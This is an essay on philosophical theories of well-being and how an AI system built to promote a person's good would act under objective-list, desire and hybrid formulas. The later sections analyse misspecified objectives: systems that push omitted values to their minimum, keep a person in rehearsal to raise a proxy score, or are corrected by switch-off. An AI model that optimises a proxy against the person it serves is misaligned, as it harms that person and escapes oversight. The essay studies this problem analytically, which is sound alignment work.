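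Evidence of this kind varies in quality. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that people often don't act on the preferences they state, sometimes because their circumstances leave them little choice or because they are giving up one value for another. Li also cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that allow for people's limited time and attention and give more weight to choices they have thought about longer.

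An assistant that treats choices as evidence can also compare several explanations of them. Suppose it thinks the radio man is equally likely to enjoy the radio or to have a compulsion. He would turn on nine radios out of ten in either case, so counting radios can't show which explanation is right. But people who enjoy the radio usually stay to listen. Suppose he would walk away 20 per cent of the time if he enjoyed it and 90 per cent of the time if he had a compulsion. Seeing him walk away once would raise the probability of a compulsion from 50 to 82 per cent, and a second time would raise it to 95 per cent, if the two occasions are independent.

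Watching the grass counter might instead make the assistant almost certain that counting appeals to him, if he stays on the lawn until dark, talks about counting at breakfast and is miserable when it snows. But the assistant could not learn by watching him, however long, whether friendships or mathematics would make him better off even if they did not appeal to him at all.

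## A person given goods she does not care about

On an objective list theory, friendship and mathematics could improve the grass counter's life even if neither ever appealed to him. A system built on such a theory needs a list of goods and a way to supply them, but it does not have to find out what attracts a person.

Imagine a system like this looks after a woman called Nora. It teaches her astronomy and Portuguese, and she learns both well. It introduces her to kind people, who grow fond of her and visit every week. It enters her for a diploma and a local essay prize, and she gets both. She goes along with all this because refusing would be more trouble. She isn't unhappy, but she takes no pleasure in any of it, wants none of it and sees no value in it. Suppose too that this will never change, however much she finds out about these things and however clearly she thinks about them. Nora's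 life scores very well on a list of knowledge, friendship and achievement, but many people would say the system has done nothing for her.

This is the alienation objection to objective list theories. As an argument, it has five steps:

1. If a plain objective list theory is true, then knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves for anyone who has them, whatever her attitudes.
2. Nora has knowledge, friendship and achievement.
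3. Nora has no favouring attitude towards any of them, and would have none under suitable conditions.
4. Nothing is good in itself for a person unless she has a favouring attitude towards it, or would have one under suitable conditions.
5. It follows from 1 and 2 that these things are good for Nora, and from 3 and 4 that they are not. So if 2, 3 and 4 are true, the plain list theory is false.

Step 4 is the interest requirement. Step 1 is true of any plain list, but a theorist can avoid it by adding a condition. Fletcher leaves open whether the goods on his list benefit people unconditionally, and someone who says they benefit a person only when she cares about them holds a hybrid theory. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, adds no such condition. He allows that some goods suit some people less well than others, but he holds that a good is no less good because a person fails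 to accept it. To resist the conclusion, he has to deny that Nora has these goods, that she would stay indifferent to them, or that the interest requirement is true.

### Whether she has the goods at all

Fletcher denies that anyone could have the goods on his list and be indifferent to everything about them. Part of being someone's friend is liking her and wanting things to go well for her. Nora's visitors are fond of her, but she is not fond of them, so they are not her friends. Fletcher thinks all six of his goods consist partly in attitudes such as affection, desire or endorsement. He agrees that some other lists would be alienating. If the only goods were living in the right kind of community, filling a certain social role and doing certain work, a person could have all three and loathe each of them.

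Attitudes enter Fletcher's theory only as parts of the goods. He holds that a person has a friendship only if she has certain attitudes towards her friend, but not that she must favour friendship for it to be good for her. The difference matters for someone like Bramble's retired colonel, who comes to love his daughter and wishes that he did not. On Fletcher's theory, the relationship can be good for the colonel although he would rather be without it.

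Reichlin finds this reply too weak. He says a man can drift into a friendship he never wanted, and then want his friend to be happy without wanting the friendship itself. But Reichlin gives much the same reply when he discusses Samantha, the philosopher Richard Arneson's example of a woman who loves someone and is loved in return, but has no positive attitude towards this. Reichlin answers that she can't deeply love unless she somehow endorses the relationship. It is hard to see why this should hold for love and not for friendship. Fletcher seems to be right about Nora's visitors, since she is indifferent to the people themselves.

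His reply does not work for knowledge. Nora can conjugate Portuguese verbs and explain an eclipse whether or not she cares about either. Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list and suggests that when it seems to benefit someone, she really benefits from reaching an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. Hooker and Reichlin both keep knowledge on their lists, and Reichlin also includes health, which people can have for years without noticing.

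Fletcher proposes a test for whether something belongs on a list of objective goods. We imagine two people whose lives contain the same goods, except that one has more of the item in question, and ask whether she is better off. If two women are both as indifferent as Nora, and one knows astronomy but it never leads to anything else in her life, it is hard to believe that she is better off than the other. A defender of knowledge can reply that the test works only for people with normal attitudes, but must then explain why those attitudes matter.

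### Achievements that a machine cannot hand over

Achievement raises a further problem for the system because, in Fletcher's account, it means succeeding in one's own aim. If the system wrote Nora's essay for her, winning a prize with it would not be her achievement.

The same would be true of someone who cares a great deal. An AI system might finish the retired schoolteacher's history of her town overnight, and write it better than she could. She would have a book, but not the achievement of having written it, and she might find it harder to go on with her own. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that automation can sever the link between human effort and the outcomes that people care about. On a desire theory, the machine's book satisfies her desire if she wanted the town to have an accurate history, but not if she wanted to write one. On a list theory, the book adds nothing to her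 achievements in either case, although it may add to her knowledge.

The system could still help her achieve something. It could find documents for her in distant archives, check her dates, or point out that the deed she relies on is a forgery. The book would still be hers after this kind of help, but if the system also chose her questions, drafted her chapters and revised her arguments, at some point the book would no longer be her achievement. Nobody has a precise rule for where that point lies, but it probably depends on which parts of the work she set out to do herself. Someone who hates indexing, for example, loses no achievement she cares about when a machine compiles the index.

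Other listed goods also need something from the person. A system can introduce her to people, but she and they have to come to like each other. It can offer her a choice, but she has to make it herself for it to add to her autonomy. It can tell her facts, but she must follow the steps of a proof to understand it. Pleasure and parts of health are easier to supply from outside, so a system that tries to raise her total quickly will favour the goods it can deliver by itself. If its measure doesn't distinguish the other goods from signs of them, such as certificates, it may supply the signs instead.

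A person may not care about even a real achievement. Suppose Nora wrote the essay herself, but only so that the system would stop asking. She aimed at something and succeeded. Fletcher says an aim is plausibly a desire, or something like one, but a person can pursue an aim that does not appeal to her, as Hawkins's newspaper writer does when she writes only to earn a living. Fletcher's claim that the goods on his list always engage the people who have them is therefore less convincing for achievement than for friendship.

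### Whether the indifference would last

Reichlin's main reply is that people like Nora hardly exist. He argues that the listed goods are good because they are desirable, by which he means that they have five features. Most people want the good most of the time. Most of those who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before. The satisfaction it brings lasts. People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it. And people miss it badly when they lose it. He thinks that friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health have all five features, but that revenge does not, because its satisfaction soon passes. He also denies that counting blades of grass is a worthwhile achievement, though he thinks stamp collecting may be one.

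If Reichlin is right, someone who takes no interest in a listed good will usually become interested after trying it. He mentions shy people who never wanted friends until somebody persuaded them to try making some. A system could therefore start by offering the listed goods, before it knows much about a person.

But Reichlin's claim is about most people, so how long should a system rely on it? Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten people as uninterested as Nora would come to enjoy company within a year, half of those within three months and nine-tenths within nine months. If Nora still feels nothing after three months, there is an 82 per cent chance that she will come to enjoy it. After nine months the chance is 47 per cent. After a year there is no reason to expect a change, but on Reichlin's theory company would still make her life better. He accepts that a few people may go on feeling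 alienated from goods that would benefit them.

The five marks also seem to fit things that are not good in themselves. Most people want a steady income, welcome it when they get it, find lasting satisfaction in it, can learn to appreciate it, and miss it badly when it stops. Yet money is good only for what it leads to. Reichlin argues that health is good in itself because it has all five marks, but if income has them too, having them doesn't show that something is good in itself. A system should also be careful about testing for the marks, since the quickest way to test whether a person would miss her friends is to separate her from them.

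### Ways of wording the requirement

Nora's permanent indifference is at least conceivable, so a list theorist who includes knowledge on the list still has to address the interest requirement. Philosophers word this requirement in several ways, and what an AI system would have to do depends on the wording.

| Wording: a thing is good in itself for a person only if ... | What a system would do |
|---|---|
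| she favours this particular instance of it | Check each lesson or visit, and count nothing on days when she doesn't care |
| she favours this instance or things of this kind | Learn her standing interests and keep serving them on a bad day |
| something about the thing itself explains attitudes she does have | Keep up activities that suit her, even if she sees no point in them |
| she is capable of caring about it | Offer things that do not interest her yet |
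| she favours it now | Help with her present plans, including mistaken ones |
| she would favour it if rational and informed | Work out what she would want and plan for that |
| she values it | Supply what she judges worthwhile, even if it leaves her empty |
| having it involves some positive feeling | Drop what she approves of but never warms to |

When a person's moods vary, it matters whether a good benefits him only if he cares about that particular instance, or whether caring about goods of that kind is enough. David loves learning, but when he reads an encyclopedia entry while he has the flu, he does not care that he has learned something. Joe has never been interested in learning anything. If a person must care about each instance, the entry does David no more good than it would do Joe, which seems too strict.

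If it is enough for a person to favour the kind of good he is given, someone has to decide how broadly to define that kind. David loves knowledge, but he may have no interest in the serial numbers of his neighbours' boilers. A system could raise its score by counting those numbers as knowledge and reciting them to him. A narrower kind, such as knowledge of how things work, would exclude the serial numbers, but the system would have to learn from David where his interest ends.

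A looser wording requires only some non-accidental connection with her attitudes. Bea has inherited a beehive. She thinks bee-keeping is a waste of time, but tending the bees calms her, and she welcomes the calm. Cici finds bee-keeping frustrating, but her partner massages her back while she does it, and she likes that. Bea's calm comes from the bee-keeping itself, while Cici's pleasure comes from the massage, so bee-keeping could meet the requirement for Bea but not for Cici. Someone may still doubt that bee-keeping is good for Bea *in itself*. If a walk would calm her just as well, a system that aimed only at her calm could let her give up the hive. It would have a reason to keep her at it only if it counted the bee-keeping separately from the calm, and she would probably object.

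The looser wordings do not help the list theorist with Nora, because we built her case to fail them. She favours neither the instance nor the kind, nothing about astronomy or company explains any attitude she has, and she could never come to care about either while remaining recognisably the same person. The looser wordings do make a difference for people like David and Bea.

### Present attitudes and better-informed ones

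Suppose a young man longs to become a philosopher but has a mistaken idea of what the career involves. If he understood it properly, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist instead. On David Sobel's view, activism is good for him, even though it does not attract him now. On Dale Dorsey's view, a thing is good for him only if he wants it now and would still want it if he considered it accurately, so neither career is good for him. A strict actualist, who counts only the attitudes people really have, holds that philosophy is good for him because he wants it.

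A system that followed Sobel would steer the young man towards politics, which looks like the alienation the requirement was supposed to prevent. One that followed the actualist would help him into a career he may soon regret. The actualist can answer that finding out what we like is part of the good of liking it. Someone learning about wine enjoys discovering a bottle and later losing her taste for it. She would miss this if a system served her only what an expert version of herself would choose. This answer is persuasive for wine, where a mistake spoils an evening, but less so for a career that takes years to train for.

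### Valuing and feeling

Fanciullo thinks the requirement is usually stated in terms of the wrong attitude. He imagines a person who eats, dances, reads and plays with constant enjoyment but happens never to value these experiences. If well-being required valuing, this life would be no better for the person than one spent staring at a wall without emotion, which is very hard to believe.

Fanciullo argues that being motivated to pursue something is not enough to make it good for a person either. His example is Ann, who finds her work tedious and meaningless, whose family manipulates her, and whose religion only shames her. She goes to meetings at work, so something must motivate her, but like Quinn's radio man, she is not attracted to what she does. His own version of the requirement is therefore *affective engagement*, a broad term for positive feelings such as liking, enjoyment, yearning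 and certain moods. Something is good in itself for a person only if having it involves some such feeling, though the feeling need not be about the good itself. A man who places no value on friendship can still benefit from it if he has had years of joy and affection with his friends.

A system using this version would have to decide what "involves" means. If it gave Nora chocolate during her astronomy lessons, she would have a positive feeling at the right time, but the feeling would have no more to do with astronomy than Cici's massage has to do with bees. The feeling has to come from the lessons in some way, and developers who left out this requirement would encourage the system to add unrelated pleasures to everything on its list.

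The difference between valuing and feeling also matters for Hannah, who has wanted a house with a white picket fence for years and thinks it essential to a good life. She buys one and still values it, but feels empty. The house can meet the requirement if valuing it is enough, but not if a positive feeling is required. A system that checked only what Hannah endorses would record a success, while one that checked her feelings would at least detect that something had gone wrong.

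None of these wordings covers harm. Even if Nora hated her visitors, the requirement would imply only that their visits do her no good. Pallies discusses two things subjectivists can say about someone who hates cats: that not having a cat is good for her, or that having one is bad for her. A system needs an addition like one of these, or it will treat giving her a cat as harmless.

### Arguments against the requirement

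Some philosophers reject the requirement. Sarch, in *Internalism about a person's good*, considers the version on which something is good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for this version succeeds and concludes that its prospects are poor. This removes some of the support for the requirement but doesn't show that it is false, and many people accept it because of cases like Nora's rather than Rosati's arguments.

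Other critics doubt that anyone can state the requirement in a way that supports subjectivism. The statement would have to be explicit, differ from subjectivism itself, and count against rival theories, and it is hard to meet all three demands together. If a person must favour each particular good, the requirement is so close to subjectivism that only subjectivists have reason to accept it. If it is enough that she could come to care about the good, hedonism and many objective-list theories also meet the requirement. Saying that a good must "fit" her or "resonate" with her relies on metaphor, so it isn't explicit. The challenge is serious for anyone who wants to argue from the requirement to subjectivism. It matters less to a developer who only wants to keep a system from counting goods like Nora's, and who can therefore accept a requirement that several theories meet.

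Alwood describes John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When one of his everyday desires is satisfied, he admits that it is but insists that this is worthless. A desire theorist has to say that John benefits and is wrong to deny it. Alwood thinks that if John is wrong like this every time, he is alienated from his own good, so desire theorists cannot object to all alienation. The case shows that a person's opinion about what is good for her can be mistaken, which is a reason for a system not to rely on her opinion alone. It gives much less support to the claim that astronomy benefits Nora, because John at least has the desires that are satisfied, while Nora has no desire for astronomy to satisfy.

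Eden Lin's *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) considers newborn babies. Things can plainly go well or badly for a baby, but a baby cannot judge that anything is worthwhile, so a theory on which well-being depends on such judgements implies that nothing is good for a baby. A subjectivist might reply that the theory covers only adults. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin argues that if a theory of this kind is false of newborns, we should think it is also false of us. Hedonism avoids this problem because the only capacity it requires is the capacity for pleasure.

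*In defence of welfare subjectivism* answers that a person's well-being depends on her judgements about what is good or bad for her, or on her desires if she is incapable of making such judgements. This explains how babies can have well-being, but it has a rather strange consequence for children as they grow up. A small child's delight in splashing through puddles can be part of her good until she becomes able to make such judgements, and from then on it counts only if she judges that it is good for her.

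Lin's argument is a good reason not to require valuing. It has less force against Fanciullo's version because, as Fanciullo points out, babies, cats and dogs can find things attractive. It also gives little support to a plain list, because a baby enjoys warmth and milk, whereas Nora enjoys nothing the system has given her. Anyone who agrees that even the lenient wordings rule out her astronomy has a reason to remove knowledge from the list, or to count it only for people with some interest in it. A list theorist can still insist that Nora benefits, but must then ask us to trust the theory over our judgement about her.

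### Good for her, but not to be forced on her

Even if the list theorist is right that Nora's lessons are good for her although she will never care about them, it does not follow that the system may make her attend. Fletcher says that something can benefit a person without others being permitted to foist it on her, and that theories of well-being do not settle what to do about people who don't want the goods on a list.

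A thing can be good for a person and still be wrong to force on her, as with the refused vaccination. Conversely, officials may be justified in quarantining a traveller because he could infect others, even if the quarantine does nothing for him.

Giving up the list would not protect people from interference, because systems built on hedonism or desire theory can also favour things a person refuses, such as the pleasure device or the sixteen-year-old's career in teaching.

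Some subjectivists expect a theory of well-being to guard against paternalism, which is interference with a person for her own good. They think it is wrong to disregard the young man's enthusiasm for philosophy because doing so neglects part of what is good for him. That may be one reason, but it also seems wrong because the career is his to choose, and that would be a reason even if philosophy did him no good.

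Hooker and Reichlin include autonomy on their lists, so on their theories a person loses something good when she is compelled. But a large enough gain in another good can outweigh that loss. If compulsory lessons take 5 units of autonomy from Nora and give her 8 units of knowledge, a system that adds up the goods will compel her. Counting autonomy in the total therefore does not replace a separate rule about consent. That rule will need exceptions for those who cannot decide for themselves, such as a newborn baby who needs to be fed.

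Reichlin's examples involve persuasion, not force. He mentions arguments that convince people to try something, conversations that change how they see their families, and support from people who care about them. A system could follow this approach by inviting Nora to things and accepting her refusals, but it would still have to decide how often to ask. Three invitations in a year might help a shy woman who would like company once she had tried it, but three a week would wear her down until she agreed to go.

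## One musician's time scored under six formulas

Under a plain objective list, lessons that don't interest Nora still add to her good, and if interest alone is enough, counting grass adds to the grass counter's good. Hybrid theorists want to avoid both results, so they consider both attitudes and worth. PhilPapers lists two influential early discussions, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

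Parfit suggested that hedonists and list theorists might each have seen "only half of the truth". Perhaps pleasure in worthless things has little or no value, and the same is true of knowledge or love without any pleasure. What is good for a person might be having knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them.

Raz holds that well-being is mainly success in pursuing worthwhile goals, and that a goal achieved without the person's own efforts adds nothing to it. Robert Adams describes well-being as enjoyment of the excellent, and the enjoyment can come later. Someone who was cold, tired and anxious for most of her swim across the English Channel can still enjoy having done it. In Shelly Kagan's version, a person is well off only if her life contains objective goods and she takes pleasure in them. Susan Wolf makes a narrower claim about meaning, which she regards as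 one element of a good life. She says meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness".

Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* sets out the structure that most of these proposals share. Something is part of a person's good if and only if it is objectively good and she engages with it in the right way, and it is part of her good because of both facts. A theorist who lists enjoyment and knowledge as separate goods is a pluralist rather than a hybrid theorist, because on that view each benefits a person even without the other.

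### The six scores

None of these philosophers gives a formula, so the six below are only illustrations. Suppose a system plans a musician's free time. It can give her 10 units of technical exercises, 6 units of work on her own songs, or 8 units of an idle phone game. The amounts differ because exercises are easy to supply and songs are slow to write. Let n be the number of units, w the worth of each unit, and i her interest in it. Both w and i range from 0 to 1. The system has to take her interests as they are.

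| Formula | Exercises (n = 10, w = 1, i = 0.1) | Her own songs (n = 6, w = 1, i = 0.9) | Idle game (n = 8, w = 0, i = 1) | Nearest theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth only: n × w | 10 | 6 | 0 | Plain objective list |
| Interest only: n × i | 1 | 5.4 | 8 | Desire theory |
| Worth, counted only if i is at least 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | List with an interest requirement |
| Product: n × w × i | 1 | 5.4 | 0 | Enjoying the good |
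| Worth amplified by interest: n × w × (1 + i) | 11 | 11.4 | 0 | List on which enjoyment adds to the goods |
| Worth plus interest: n × (w + i) | 11 | 11.4 | 8 | Pluralism |

If a formula counts only worth, the exercises score highest, because they are as worthwhile as the songs, unit for unit, and the system can supply more of them. The game scores highest if only her interest counts, since it absorbs her slightly more than songwriting does and there is more of it.

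Her songs score highest under the other four formulas. The threshold excludes the exercises because they bore her and the game because it has no worth. The product also requires both worth and interest but counts them by degree, so the exercises keep a tenth of their worth. Amplification gives the exercises full credit for their worth and nearly doubles the credit for the songs. The sum gives the exercises and songs the same scores as amplification, since w + i equals w × (1 + i) when w is 1. The two formulas differ only on the game, which scores zero under amplification but gets credit for her interest under the sum.

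In the terms of *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019), the threshold and product formulas are *radical* hybrids, because neither worth nor interest has any value alone. Amplification is *asymmetrical*, because only worth has value alone. A *moderate* hybrid gives some value to each alone and more to the combination. Adding the product to the sum would give a moderate hybrid, with scores of 12, 16.8 and 8.

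Small changes in the amounts would reverse some of these results. Under amplification or the sum, the system would need only about 10.4 units of exercises to match the songs, so a slightly more efficient practice app would change the choice. Under the product, it would need 54. Under the sum, 12 units of the game would also beat the songs. The sum's result also depends on how much weight interest gets relative to worth. If the formula becomes w + k × i, the songs win only when k is between about 0.9 and 2.3. The exercises win below that range, and the game wins above it.

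Woodard warns against claims about what all hybrid theories imply, because the same two factors can be combined in so many ways. In an example of Heathwood's that he discusses, we want to reward a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but only mildly enjoy Miles Davis. Suppose Davis has a worth of 1 and the friend's enjoyment would be 0.3, while Madonna has a worth of 0.2 and the enjoyment would be 1. Multiplying worth by enjoyment gives Davis the higher score, 0.3 to 0.2, but a Davis concert seems a poor reward. Squaring the enjoyment before multiplying gives Madonna the higher score, 0.2 to 0.09. Both formulas are hybrids, but Heathwood's complaint applies only to the first.

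All six formulas also have a defect that matters for an optimiser. They score an even split between two activities as the average of the two, so a mixed week can never beat the best single activity. Hurka describes a "balancing" structure that avoids this by making a good worth more to someone who has had less of it. Suppose her good is the square root of her total worth plus the square root of her total interest, and the songs are unavailable. Exercises alone score 4.2 and the game alone scores 2.8, but an even split scores 4.4.

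### Whether a worthless game does her any good

The game scores zero under four of the six formulas. Hooker argues against theories of this kind with the example of Ajay, who already has some success at worthwhile goals. Ajay then discovers a drink he can savour each night before bed, or begins to have especially pleasant dreams. Hooker thinks this raises Ajay's well-being, though only a little.

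Hybrid theorists can answer that such pleasures have more worth than they seem to. Adams says physical pleasure is normally an enjoyment of healthy life, which is an excellence. Kagan suggests that in any pleasant sensation a person may be enjoying the goodness of her own body. Woodard points out that this does not cover other pleasures, such as the pleasure of counting grains of sand. Kagan's suggestion would also be risky in a specification, because a system could use it to defend the pleasure device.

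Matters of mere taste make a stronger case. Suppose the musician likes jasmine tea much more than mint. Nothing about jasmine tea merits liking it more, but it would be odd to deny that it is better for her. Some philosophers conclude that a person's attitudes can make something good for them even when it has no worth of its own, at least where nothing objectively valuable is at stake.

They add that this concession is hard to confine to tastes and smells. If liking a flavour can make it good for her, why can't wanting a complete set of bottle caps make the set good for her? She knows exactly what the tea tastes like, but she may be mistaken about what owning the bottle caps would be like. That difference is a reason to count only well-informed desires, but it does not show that the things desired must have worth.

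The argument from taste is convincing for small additions. Ten minutes of the game is surely better for her than ten minutes of staring at a wall, if the rest of her week is unchanged. The sum can reflect this, unlike the product. But the credit the sum gives the game here also puts the game ahead at 12 units. A developer who accepts the argument could limit how much idle enjoyment counts, or count it only where it displaces nothing worthwhile.

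### Whether dull exercises do her any good

Objectivists complain that hybrid theories also neglect worthwhile things that a person does not want. In *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, Lauinger gives the example of health. If health is part of someone's good only when she desires it, then being healthy is not in itself good for a person who does not desire it. The philosopher David Brink argues similarly that an intellectually and emotionally shallow life is bad for someone with normal capacities, even if she would aspire to it after ideal deliberation.

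Lauinger defends a hybrid theory on which the basic goods, such as health, friendship and accomplishment, benefit a person if and only if she desires them. His main reply is that nearly everyone desires them, though people seldom notice. If a man takes the subway to see paintings and later flies to see mountains, a standing desire for beauty best explains both trips. A recluse may want friends but fear being hurt, and a depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish something but expect to fail.

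That leaves a few people who really lack one of these desires. Lauinger thinks some severely autistic people have neither a desire for friendship nor the capacity for it, and he argues that nobody can benefit from a good she cannot take part in. That argument does not apply to Nora, who is able to learn astronomy. Lauinger could exclude her on other grounds, because he considers only cases that we have good evidence could occur in a world like ours. That is a sensible way to choose cases, but it does not tell us what would be good for someone like Nora if she existed.

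His theory also changes the musician's scores. If a person wants aesthetic experience, a beautiful song can be good for her even if she has never heard of it and so doesn't want that song in particular. Likewise, exercises that count as accomplishment could benefit the musician if she cares about accomplishment in general, however much they bore her. Suppose the interest score measures her interest in accomplishment instead of her interest in the exercises, and that it is 0.9. Under the threshold, the exercises now score 10 and beat the songs, and under the product they win by 9 to 5.4.

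But exercises are probably not accomplishments. Lauinger says that an athlete's painful training is good for him only as a means to strength and success in his sport, and much the same seems true of practicing scales. If so, the exercises should have a worth of 0 in themselves, and the songs would score higher even on worth alone.

Mistakenly giving even a small reward to a means as if it were an end can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple model in which an agent can reach a valuable goal or remain at a stage that is useful only for reaching it. Even if the agent's objective gives that stage only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent may stay there forever. Similarly, suppose a concert is worth 100 points to the musician, and after each one she needs a year before she is ready to rehearse for the next. One concert a year averages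 about 2 points a week. A system that wrongly gives rehearsal 5 points a week will get a higher score by keeping her in rehearsal and never letting her perform.

Hurka objects to radical hybrids even where the activity is plainly excellent. He imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for money and would count blades of grass instead if it paid better. This Woods has plenty of pleasure and love in his life and enjoys walking down the fairways in the sun, but takes no interest in golf itself. Radical theories imply that his life goes no better than if he earned the same money, with the same attitudes, by counting grass, which Hurka finds hard to accept.

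A hybrid theorist could answer with Kagan's distinction between how well a person's *life* is going and how well off *the person* is. The golf may make Woods's life better without making him better off. Woodard notes that a critic may insist that the intuition is only about well-being. Still, the distinction fits the musician fairly well. Her technique might make her career more impressive while doing little for her, and a system asked to promote her good has not been asked to make her more impressive.

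### What the interest has to be in

Hurka also points out that "meets", in Wolf's slogan, can mean either that a pleasure and a worthwhile activity occur at the same time or that the pleasure is in the activity. Someone who reads poetry while eating chocolate, but takes pleasure only in the chocolate, satisfies only the first meaning. Hybrid theorists need the person to take pleasure in the poetry for what makes it worthwhile, so a man who is pleased to be reading it only because it will impress a possible lover does not qualify.

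A system can easily lose this distinction when it totals worth and interest separately. Suppose it splits the musician's time evenly, with 5 units of exercises and 4 of the game. Her total worth is 5 and her total interest is 4.5, and multiplying the totals gives 22.5. Exercises alone would score 10 on this method and the game alone 0, so the split looks much better than either. But she is spending half her time on worthwhile exercises that bore her and the other half on an absorbing game that has no worth. If the system multiplies worth by interest for each unit of activity before adding, the split scores only 0.5.

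Hurka then argues that pleasure matters to these theories because it is a *fitting* response to something good. Pain can be fitting too, as when a person regrets her own failure. If fit is what counts, the musician's wince at a wrong note contributes to her good in the same way as her delight in a right one, although it would lower any interest score based on enjoyment. Whether a response fits its object does not depend on what she thinks of the response, so Hurka concludes that the theories combine two objective features rather than an objective and a subjective one. A system that followed this version would have to judge whether her reactions were appropriate, which it could not do by measuring her enjoyment.

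Hurka then asks whether the combination has any extra value. Aristotle took pleasure in what he wrongly believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. Hurka thinks this pleasure was significantly good even though the knowledge did not exist, because loving knowledge is a kind of virtue. If worth and a fitting attitude are each significantly good alone, a life with only one of them may be worse simply because it lacks the other. This favours the sum over the product, though Hurka's sum would count only fitting attitudes, not every kind of interest. He leaves open that some hybrid theory may be true. His argument is weaker for someone who agrees with Hooker that moral virtue is not an element of well-being, since Aristotle's pleasure would then count only as pleasure.

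Some hybrid theories combine two attitudes and leave worth out. In one that Woodard describes, proposed by Hawkins in 2010, a person's informed preferences have priority in ranking her possible lives as long as her feelings are above a certain level. Below that level, she is miserable enough to misjudge what is worthwhile, so her feelings have priority. If the musician became depressed and declared her songs pointless, a system using this theory would try to relieve the depression before accepting her judgment.

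### A list that leaves interest out

Developers might choose worth alone because listing worthwhile activities is easier than measuring interest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves two theorems about what happens when an objective omits something that matters to a person.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute she cares about. Her utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and the system improves those as far as resources allow.

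The first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were not, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute it does count, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe that this outcome need not be bad for the person.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. The supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), loosely explains this condition to mean that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. It holds if and only if *every* incomplete objective of this type eventually drives her utility down to any level, however low, provided that an omitted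 attribute can fall far enough.

To apply this to the musician, let w now stand for the total worth in her week and i for her total interest, each measured from the point where the two are in balance. Favourite pieces, breaks and a patient teacher all take time that could go into more exercises, so suppose each extra unit of worth costs one unit of interest. Suppose also that her good is

U = 10 − 2^(−w) − 2^(−i)

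Each further unit of worth then helps her half as much as the one before, and each further unit of lost interest hurts her twice as much.

| Worth, w | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, i | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Her good, U | 5.75 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 5.75 | 1.9 | −6.1 |

A system that counts only worth and starts from the left makes her life better at first. After w = 0 it makes her life worse, while its own score keeps rising. If her interest can't fall below −1, the system stops at 7.5 and she is still better off than when it began. If her interest can fall to −4 or lower, as boredom deepens into loathing, she ends up far worse off.

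The theorem doesn't show that interest is part of her good. If a plain list theory is true, the system has omitted nothing that matters. The theorem's condition also fails if worth and interest trade one for one and count equally, as in the simple sum, because the system can then go on exchanging interest for worth without making her better or worse off. The model assumes that interest always uses up resources, but in practice a musician who likes a piece usually practises it better, so a system might keep her interested up to a point as a means to more worth. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also raised concerns about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and how hard the conditions are to understand.

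*Avoiding the Midas Touch* considers two remedies. The first requires the system to keep every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. For the musician, the system could add only exercises that leave her interest unchanged, so it would have to monitor her interest even though its objective omits it. The second remedy lets her revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the system off. If the objective always contains the attributes that currently matter most to her, and the system never lowers the others needlessly, small improvements in its score also improve her life. Without the assumption about needless damage, only switching the system off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss.

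More recent work also suggests that a limited system can safely use a cruder objective. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if developers restrict the agent's capabilities enough, some proxy will improve on the present, however little information they can supply. In the table, a system too weak to raise worth above 0 would only benefit the musician.

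*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the effect of optimising a proxy hard depends on the most extreme cases. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors in the proxy, hard optimisation remains useful. As large errors become relatively more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. The developers of a practice planner would therefore need to know how the score goes wrong for very unusual schedules, and they could learn little about this from trials on ordinary ones.

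### Choosing without knowing the right formula

Developers who can't tell which theory of well-being is true might average the six formulas. With equal weights, they average 5.7 for the exercises, 7.6 for the songs and 2.7 for the game. The songs do well partly because several of the formulas combine the same two factors in different ways. There are countless other ways to combine them, and adding ten more would favor the songs further without making hybrid theories any more likely to be true. Each theory's total weight should therefore reflect how probable it is, however many formulas represent it.

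Averaging also needs a common unit. Suppose the two pure formulas, worth only and interest only, are equally likely to be right. The averages are 5.5, 5.7 and 4, so the songs score highest. But if developers measure interest from 0 to 10 rather than 0 to 1, the averages become 10, 30 and 40, and the game scores highest. Neither theory provides a rate for converting interest into worth. A plain list theorist has no basis for choosing either scale, because on that theory interest has no value of its own.

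A common way around the problem is to rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Adding the two rescaled scores gives 1 for the exercises, 1.23 for the songs and 1 for the game. Suppose the system then finds a second game, also worthless, that could hold her full attention for 50 units. This raises the top of the interest scale, so the songs drop to 0.69 while the exercises stay at 1. The exercises now rank above the songs, although neither has changed. A system that keeps finding new options would keep re-ranking the old ones.

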